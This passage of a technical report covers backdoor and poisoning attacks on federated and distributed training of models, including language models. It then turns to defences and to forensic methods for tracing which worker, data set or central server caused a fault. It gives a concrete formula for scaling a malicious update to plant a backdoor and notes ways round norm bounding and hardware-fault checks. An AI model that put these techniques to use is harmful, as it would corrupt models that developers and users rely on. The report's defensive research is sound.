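Boudou and colleagues checked this in a simulation with 15 workers, one record per worker and a model with a single parameter. Lying workers caused more generalisation error than the worst possible poisoning for every number of attackers from one to seven, including when attackers made up less than a third of the workers. The simulation is far simpler than real training. Several earlier teams had seen the same difference on image data, but they may have compared strong false gradients with weak poison. The proof shows that this can't fully explain the difference, at least for convex problems, this aggregation rule and large numbers of attackers.

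The results from 2024 and 2026 are compatible. How well a model fits its training data depends on how far attackers can push each update in the wrong direction, and in the worst case they can push it about as far by poisoning data as by lying about their updates. Generalisation depends on how strongly the trained model reacts to a change in one record, and attackers can do more harm there if they can watch the training and respond. The 2024 paper also assumes that honest workers draw fresh examples at every step, so there is no fixed training set to overfit, while the 2026 paper assumes they reuse the same records. Pretraining a language model, which uses most of its text only a few times, is probably closer to the 2024 setting, while several rounds of fine-tuning on a small data set are closer to the 2026 one.

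### What attackers achieved in experiments

Experiments with backdoors produced much larger differences than these theorems suggest. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) trained a model to predict the next word in posts by about 80,000 Reddit users, treating each user as a participant. The attacker wanted the model to complete a certain phrase with a chosen word, for example "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious".

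A participant who merely trains on poisoned posts has little influence, because the server averages its update with many others and later rounds wear the effect away. A participant who can send any update can multiply it to make up for the averaging:

false report = current model + 100 × (backdoored model − current model)

The factor of 100 fits this experiment's settings. If the honest changes roughly cancel out, as they do late in training, the average is the backdoored model. A single such report raised the backdoor's success to almost 100%, after which it slowly declined.

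According to the paper's introduction, 8 participants sending false updates achieved an average success rate of 50% over many rounds, while data poisoning needed 400 participants to match them. The results section gives the shares of participants as 0.01% and 2.5%, which would be about 8 and 2,000 participants. Data poisoning therefore needed either 50 or 250 times as many participants, depending on which figure is right. In a test on CIFAR-10, the shares were 1% and 20%. The data poisoners in these comparisons used a simple method, so the figures may exaggerate the gap.

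In the Gboard study described earlier, Shejwalkar and colleagues found a similar pattern for attacks that make the whole model worse. On CIFAR-10, poisoned data from 0.1% of participants lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 85.1%, while false updates from only 0.01% lowered it to 82.9%. On a data set of shopping records, with the same shares of participants, poisoned data lowered accuracy from 85.4% to 85.3% and false updates lowered it to 76.4%.

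They nevertheless concluded that simple defences, such as norm bounding, are enough for realistic federated systems. In norm bounding, the server shrinks any update longer than a fixed limit. With simple defences in place, attackers who controlled 1% of the participants reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point in most settings. Capping how much data each participant may contribute also worked well against data poisoning. In simulated systems of 50 organisations, such as banks or hospitals, data poisoning did no harm even with plain averaging.

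This conclusion depends on how many participants an attacker can control. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.01% of participants realistic for an attacker who sends false updates, since the attacker has to buy or break into each phone and keep its software working. They put the price of a phone at about $25, so 0.01% of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million before engineering costs. A state could afford that, but they argue that criminals with the same access would earn more by stealing passwords. They also assume that the operator keeps out fake accounts. Farhadkhani and colleagues are less reassured, because on their theory an attacker may not need to break into any device, and they point out that Facebook reported removing about six billion fake accounts in 2019.

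Later findings limit this conclusion further but don't overturn it. Experiments by Bouaziz and colleagues showed that poisoning 1% of the data can ruin a neural network trained with plain averaging, but only if the attacker can renew the poison at every step. Google's newer keyboard system computes the gradients on Google's own servers, which removes the attacker that did the most damage in these tests and leaves the weaker one.

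Backdoors remain the main exception, because Shejwalkar and colleagues didn't test them. Norm bounding would block an update multiplied by 100, but Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe an attacker who multiplies the update only as far as the limit allows, and they found that smaller factors could still plant a working backdoor. A developer of a very large federated system can therefore rely on simple defences against general damage, but not against backdoors.

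### What a proof of correct computation changes

If workers that lie about their gradients are more dangerous than workers with poisoned data, a developer can benefit from forcing workers to compute their gradients honestly. A zero-knowledge proof lets a worker show that its gradient follows from a particular data set without revealing the data. The worker first commits to the data set, for instance by publishing its hash, and then attaches a proof to each gradient it reports.

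This takes away both advantages in the 20-worker example. A lying worker can no longer send 2.06 if no record has a gradient above 1, and it can't switch data when an honest worker's report changes. By Boudou and colleagues' measure, the figure for 9 lying workers among 20 drops from 2.12 to 0.82. The commitment would also stop the attack that remakes poisoned images at every step. For the full benefit, the proof should also fix which records the worker uses at each step, because a worker that chose its batches freely could still react to some extent.

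The proof doesn't prevent data poisoning. A hospital that invents patient records before the commitment will compute correct gradients from them, and every proof will be valid. The proof can check that an age lies between 0 and 120, but not that the patient exists. Farhadkhani and colleagues point out that a data poisoner can hand over its entire data set, show that it did every calculation as instructed, and insist that the data reflects its honest opinion. When people disagree about the right answer, as they do about which posts are abusive, the server can't easily refute this claim, and discarding unusual data may silence a minority.

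A proof would give more protection in some pipeline runs. If the attacker in the finance experiment had to prove that every change to its stage's parameters followed from the assigned work, it could not add its prepared backdoor and would have nothing else to falsify. A participant who also supplied training examples could still poison them.

### Why these results don't reach the central authority

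All of these theorems assume that the server applies the chosen rule, but a captured server can ignore it, whatever proofs the workers attach to their reports. The equivalence also doesn't extend to attacks on the server, because an attacker who can replace the finished model file doesn't need to find data or gradients that would have produced it.

Shejwalkar and colleagues note that someone who controls 10% or more of an app's users is more likely to be an insider at the company that makes the app than a hacker with millions of phones. Such an insider can probably also control the server. Many experiments with large attacker shares may therefore describe a situation in which the aggregation rule no longer matters.

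For attacks that make a model generally worse, the defences overlap as follows:

| Defence | Poisoned workers | Poison in everyone's data | Lying workers | Captured centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust rule at the server | Limits the damage | No | Limits the damage | No |
| Filter inside each worker and at the server | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | No |
| Proof of each worker's computation | No | No | Reduces them to data poisoners | No |

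The server could in principle also prove that it did its own calculations correctly and that the released file is the result of the last step. That would stop it from inventing an update, but whoever runs the centre would still choose the code, the starting model and much of the data. An open run therefore needs at least two kinds of protection, one for the workers and their data and one for the centre. A company that trains on its own machines has less reason to worry about dishonest workers, but it still needs separate protection for its data and its central controls.

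### Whether a large model can be both accurate and secure

In *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (2023), El Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues argued that large models can't combine high accuracy with strong security guarantees, because an accurate model needs enormous amounts of data from many different people, some of whom are malicious. Bouaziz and colleagues, who include the 2023 paper's lead author, summarise a central theorem that no method can estimate the honest average with an error below a certain threshold, which rises with the size of the model and the diversity of the data.

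A related result from the equivalence paper helps to show how much this rules out. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that with F malicious users among N, no method can guarantee that the global model ends up closer to the honest average than

F/(N − F) × (the largest disagreement between two honest users)

The unavoidable error is two-thirds of the largest disagreement between honest users when 40% of users are malicious, about a hundredth when 1% are, and about a thousandth when 0.1% are. Perfect security is therefore impossible whenever honest users disagree, but the theorem allows very good security when few users are malicious.

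It is also unclear whether larger models are more vulnerable. If two honest users' models differ by 0.1 in every parameter, the distance between them is 100 for a million parameters and about 3,160 for a billion. With 1% malicious users, the unavoidable error rises from about 1 to 32, but it remains a hundredth of the distance between the honest users' models. The larger error matters only if an attacker can concentrate it in the few parameters that affect a particular behaviour, as the attack on Krum did. Size can also help the defender, because honest users' models differ less when the model is big enough to fit everyone's data.

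The experiments don't support the strongest reading of the claim. In tests by Shejwalkar and colleagues, realistic numbers of attackers barely affected accuracy once the server limited the length of updates. However, those tests used small models, and the claim is about large models trained on text that strangers wrote.

Backdoors are a bigger problem for large models than the error this theorem bounds. That error shrinks with the attackers' share, but the gibberish backdoor did not weaken as the poisoned share fell. A large model can therefore be accurate on ordinary inputs and still be insecure, even where the theorem allows the average error to be tiny. The theorem also assumes that the defender has only the contributions to go on. It doesn't account for a developer who knows where the data came from, has a trusted set of test examples, or restricts what the finished model may do.

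## Finding out which attacker caused a fault

Suppose a company discovers that its new coding agent sometimes downloads and runs an unknown program. The behaviour alone doesn't reveal the culprit, because poisoned data, a lying worker and a captured centre can all produce the same backdoor. However, they leave different traces in the training records, so an investigator can test for them in turn:

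1. Repeat recorded training steps on trusted hardware, starting from the recorded parameters and data. If a result doesn't match, suspect the worker that reported it.
2. If the steps match, compare the data with an independent record and retrain without any suspect part. If the fault disappears, suspect data poisoning.
3. If the data is sound, have an outsider rebuild the code and reproduce a stretch of training. If the outsider's result differs, suspect the central authority.

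The first test doesn't check the data or the code, so a worker that calculates correctly from poisoned data passes it. A captured centre also passes if the investigator repeats the steps with the same altered code. Even a mismatch doesn't prove that the false step caused the backdoor. To check this, the investigator can replace the false result with the correct one, continue training from there and see whether the backdoor still appears.

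The investigator also needs a saved copy of each worker's inputs. In a pipeline, an honest machine that received false activations will produce strange results, and only its saved inputs can show that it calculated correctly. In federated learning, the investigator can't repeat a participant's calculation unless the participant hands over its private data.

### Repeating a worker's calculation

Developers can build the first test into the training run by giving the same task to several workers. *Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training* (Konstantinidis, Vaswani and Ramamoorthy, 2022) describes an earlier system, DRACO, that recovers the exact result honest workers would produce, even if q workers return false results. DRACO needs 2q + 1 copies of every task so that the honest copies outnumber the false ones. Tolerating five false results per task takes eleven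 times the computation.

The Aspis system uses fewer copies of each task and records which workers return different results. For example, suppose two of seven workers are malicious, and each possible group of three workers gets one task, making 35 tasks in total. An honest worker can disagree with at most the two malicious workers, so the server can flag any worker that disagrees with three or more others. The malicious workers can therefore outvote an honest worker in only 2 of the 35 tasks without being flagged.

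Verde, a system from the company Gensyn, repeats work only after a disagreement. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, consider a client who gives the same job to two companies, called trainers, and gets back two different models. A referee with little computing power finds the false one. For a run of 8,000 steps, it could work like this:

1. Each trainer sends the referee hashes of 20 checkpoints, which are 400 steps apart. The referee finds the first one that differs.
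2. The trainers repeat those 400 steps and send 20 more hashes, now 20 steps apart. They then repeat the disputed 20 steps and send a hash for each, which identifies the first step where they differ.
3. The trainers break that step into single operations, such as one matrix multiplication, and send hashes of the inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first operation that differs.
4. If the trainers agree on that operation's inputs but not on its output, the referee calculates it. If they disagree on the inputs or on the operation itself, the referee can settle the matter from the earlier hashes or the model's description.

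Each trainer repeats only about 5% of the run, and the referee needs roughly a hundredth of the computing power required to run the model. The method finds the correct result if at least one trainer is honest. If both report the same false result, the referee has no dispute to resolve. An investigator can take the honest trainer's place by repeating the run on a trusted machine, and the same search then finds the first false operation.

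### Why an honest result may not match

Computers round after almost every operation, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total of 100.8 rounds to 101.

Repeating a training step on a different model of graphics processor (GPU) can change the last digits of the result, even if the worker was honest. One cause is that GPUs split long sums into many parts, and different models split them differently. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists other causes: some chips round once instead of twice when they multiply and add, some treat extremely small numbers as zero, and different chips generate different random numbers from the same seed.

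The investigator could accept small differences between the original run and the rerun. *TAO* (2025) sets a separate tolerance for each kind of operation, which lets the original run keep its normal speed. But small errors that an attacker introduces within the tolerance can still add up, as they do against robust aggregation rules.

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, therefore repeat the work on the same type of chip with the same software and require an exact match. They repeated 2,100 fine-tuning steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and every bit matched. The settings and records needed for this made training a 7-billion-parameter model 13% to 50% slower.

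Matching results across different chips is harder. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), the trainer calculates at higher precision and records how it rounded certain results, so that an auditor can round them the same way. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) instead worked out how several generations of Nvidia chips round, and reproduced their matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor. The auditor then doesn't need the same GPUs, but would also have to reproduce the other operations in a training step, such as adding up gradients from different machines.

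Gensyn fixed the order of every operation for OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters that it trained on 48 data-centre GPUs, so anyone can repeat any pretraining step on ordinary hardware and check the result against a published hash. Donaghy and colleagues report that training this way takes about five times as long as with optimised standard software. Their speed measurements imply almost seven times as long if hashing the model after every step is included. Auditors also rely on Gensyn's software library, so an error in it could appear in both the original step and the repeat.

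### The odds of a spot check

Repeating an entire run takes at least as much computation as the run itself, so an investigator will usually check a random sample. If each step has a chance p of selection and k steps are false, the chance of checking at least one false step is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Share of steps checked | 1 false step | 10 false steps | 300 false steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 95% |
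| 5% | 5% | 40% | Over 99.9% |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | Over 99.9% |

Checking a small share of the training steps is enough against an attacker who must falsify hundreds of them, but not against one who needs only ten. The developer can improve the odds by limiting how much any one step can change the model. Asvadishirehjini, Kantarcioglu and Malin (2020), in *GOAT*, did this with image classifiers by clipping each gradient inside trusted hardware, which forced an attacker to falsify many steps to plant a backdoor. By their formula, if a tenth of all steps are false, about 65 random checks catch the attacker 99.9% of the time, however long the run. If only one step in a thousand is false, the same detection rate requires about 6,900 checks.

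These odds hold only if the attacker can't predict which steps the investigator will check. In ReplayAudit, the training company must commit to its full record by handing over hashes before anyone draws the random sample. Xia and colleagues tested this on a 100-step run with two false reports and one skipped update. A sample of ten steps exposed one of the false reports. The check stopped there without reaching the skipped update, so an investigator who wants to find every fault has to continue after finding the first.

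Checking steps more often if the loss or the parameters had changed unusually cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests where the learning rate was too high in some steps. It increased audit time by 38% when the false steps were skipped updates, because these didn't look unusual in the record. An attacker who knows the method could make false steps look ordinary, so some of the steps to check should always be chosen at random.

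### Proof-of-learning and cryptographic proofs

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed that a trainer save intermediate models and the data used to get from each one to the next. A verifier repeats the parts of training where the parameters changed most and accepts the record if the results are close enough to the saved models. The proposal assumed that faking a convincing record would take at least as much work as real training.

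Five months later, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, showed that this was wrong. A forger can invent the intermediate models first, then adjust a data point until training on it appears to lead from one model to the next. Their forged proofs passed verification and took much less work than honest ones. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) reports that a later study found "systemic vulnerabilities" in the method, and that fixing them will require a better understanding of how training works.

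A series of checkpoints that roughly fits together is weak evidence that the training happened as described. Requiring an exact match makes forgery much harder. It also helps if an outsider receives hashes of the data before training begins, because the forger then can't invent data points later to fit the checkpoints.

Anyone can check a cryptographic proof quickly, without repeating the training or setting a tolerance, but producing the proof is slow. *VeriLoRA* (2025) was the first such system for fine-tuning a large language model with a small adapter. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that VeriLoRA takes two to four minutes to prove one step for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Proving 10,000 steps on one GPU would take two to four weeks, while the training takes less than an hour. *Verifiable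 Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports proving each step in 17 to 31 seconds on more hardware, and a laptop can check its combined proof for 10,000 steps in about an eighth of a second.

These figures cover only adapters. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider proving the full training of a large language model too computationally demanding to be practical. They instead prove that a finished model achieves a stated result on test data that the auditor chooses after the trainer has committed to the parameters. The proof takes about a minute or less for the main operations of a model with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters. A backdoored model could still pass such a test.

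### Telling a faulty chip from a lying worker

If a repeated step gives a different result and rounding can't explain the difference, the worker's hardware may be defective. When a chip returns a wrong result without an error message, engineers call it silent data corruption.

In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained identical models on healthy machines and on 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests. Their software gave exactly the same results on every healthy machine, so any difference came from the defects. The errors were mostly small, and the largest error in one step's gradient was 5.1% of the gradient's length. During pretraining, the loss on the defective machines looked the same as on the healthy ones, even though the models' parameters were drifting apart.

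Most models that Ma and colleagues fine-tuned on defective machines worked about as well as those fine-tuned on healthy ones. But in one case the loss jumped near the end of training, and the model got every question in a reading test wrong, while the healthy machine's model got 91% right. The defects were intermittent. One machine trained correctly for about 450 steps before its parameters began to drift. A defective machine may therefore get a disputed step right when it repeats it, which makes its first, wrong result look deliberate.

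Silent data corruption is common enough that an investigator should expect it in any large run. Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 to silent corruption, which *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports as 1.4% of unexpected GPU interruptions. Google estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 37 interruptions from numerical problems or silent corruption on about 32,000 GPUs, or 5.5% of the total. This category is broader, so the higher share doesn't prove that corruption has become more frequent. Engineers often had to investigate these cases by hand.

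In a company's own cluster, a single mismatch is therefore more likely to come from a bad chip than from an attacker. In an open run, where strangers supply the machines, the investigator has less reason to assume an accident. A few further tests can help:

- Move the worker's job to other hardware. A hardware fault stays with the old machine, while errors caused by malicious software can move with the job.
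- Run the suspect machine under heavy load for a long time, since some defects appear only at certain temperatures or levels of use.
- Compare the errors across steps and machines. Errors that always strengthen the same backdoor suggest intent, and so do identical errors from several machines with the same owner, unless they share a software bug.

An attacker can imitate a faulty chip, so these tests may not distinguish an attack from an accident. The developer can still exclude the machine and repair the run. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd and Wiesner, 2026) found that recomputing the latest step whenever an update looks harmful removes most of the damage. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) protects the most vulnerable calculations and adds 1.65% to 6.76% to the running time. Both methods are designed for accidental faults,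 and an attacker whose false updates look normal may evade them.

### Testing the data

If the steps match, the investigator compares each data file's hash with the recorded hash that someone outside the training team has kept. A mismatch means the file changed after its hash was recorded, through tampering or a storage error. A match doesn't rule out poisoning, because the data may have been poisoned before the hash was recorded.

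Banerjee, a researcher at the policy institute IAPS, suggests running the whole training set through the finished model and watching for misbehaviour. This could reveal both the backdoor and its trigger, but only if the set is complete and contains the trigger. Even one pass through the data would take roughly a third of the computation used in training.

Some poisoned data would also look harmless to an investigator who found it. Banerjee describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model on 90 facts that matched Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. No single fact identified him, but the model took on his persona.

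A developer might also have used undeclared data. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) proposes a signed record, made during training, that lets an outsider check whether a particular text went into the model. Making this record slowed the training of a 2-billion-parameter model by at most 19%. The fast version depends on a disguised program on the trainer's computer, and assumes that the trainer can't alter or imitate it.

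Retraining without the suspicious documents can show whether they contributed to the backdoor. It should start from the last checkpoint before they entered the run, with neutral text in their place so that everything else keeps its order. The result can mislead, because enough poison may remain elsewhere to keep the backdoor working. The backdoor may also weaken by chance, since Hu and colleagues found large differences between otherwise similar training runs. A second run that removes the same amount of randomly chosen text instead gives a fair comparison.

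Retraining can also lead an investigator to attribute a fault entirely to the data when the software was the main cause. In the attack by Rahaman and colleagues, a malicious extension amplified a single poisoned image. Removing the image would remove the backdoor but leave the extension in place for the next attack. The investigator should therefore also retrain with the suspect data on freshly installed software from another source. If the backdoor no longer appears, the data alone can't have caused it.

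### Testing the central authority

The outsider in the third test should work independently from the start, building the programs from source code with their own tools, obtaining every extension separately, and choosing which stretch of training to reproduce. They should also compare the released file's hash with that of the last checkpoint. If the hashes differ and nobody can document a legitimate change, someone with access to the release has probably replaced or altered the model.

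A different software version can cause an innocent mismatch, so the outsider has to rule that out before accusing anyone. A match clears only the stretch of training they reproduced, and it doesn't clear the starting parameters or the random numbers.

The 2024 ByteDance case illustrates what happens without such a test. ByteDance said in a social media post that it had fired an intern in August, Fox Business reported in *Social media giant parent fires intern for 'maliciously' interfering with AI project*. It published the post only in October, after rumours had spread on Chinese social media. According to it-daily's *Alleged damage of 10 million dollars*, the rumours claimed that the intern had altered code to disrupt training on more than 8,000 GPUs and caused tens of millions of dollars in damage. An audio recording that surfaced on 18 October drew more attention to the rumours. ByteDance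 disputed some of them.

The public learned of the alleged sabotage through a leak, about two months after the firing. The only public evidence is the company's account and the intern's denial. If an outsider had held dated hashes of the code, investigators could have shown whether the code changed in June and July, and repeated the affected steps with the original version. To identify the person responsible, they would also have needed access records that neither the intern nor any colleague could edit.

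### What stored checkpoints and logs can prove

Developers may discover a backdoor months after training. If they have kept the model's checkpoints, an investigator who knows the trigger can find out when the backdoor entered. For example, a run of 80,000 steps with a checkpoint every 100 steps has 800 checkpoints. The investigator tests the middle one, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. About ten tests narrow the search to 100 steps. The investigator can then examine the data, code changes and workers involved in those steps.

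This search works best if the backdoor appeared suddenly and then stayed, because one that grew gradually has no clear starting point. A pretrained checkpoint may also contain a backdoor without showing it, as in the experiments by Hu and colleagues, so the investigator may have to fine-tune each checkpoint briefly before testing it.

To let an investigator repeat the training, Xia and colleagues save the model's parameters along with the optimiser's running averages, the state of the random number generator, the learning-rate schedule and the position in the data. Without this extra state, repeating even an honest run can produce different parameters.

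Checkpoints can also expose cruder tampering. Banerjee points out that random changes to the parameters cause a sudden rise in the loss, which is obvious when compared with the values saved with earlier checkpoints, but developers in a hurry may never make that comparison.

Logs and checkpoints kept by the central authority can provide evidence that it caused a fault, but they can't prove that it didn't. If an outsider can't reproduce a recorded step, the record is evidence against whoever produced it. Even if the outsider reproduces every step they try, the authority may still have released a different model or falsified a few steps that nobody checked. Hashing the records doesn't solve this on its own, because the authority can hash a false record as easily as a true one.

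The records are stronger evidence if the authority has to give up control over them during training. It can send a hash of every checkpoint, data file and code version to an outside organisation as the run proceeds, and let outsiders choose which steps to repeat. The authority then can't change the records after someone finds a backdoor, or steer investigators towards the steps that were run honestly.
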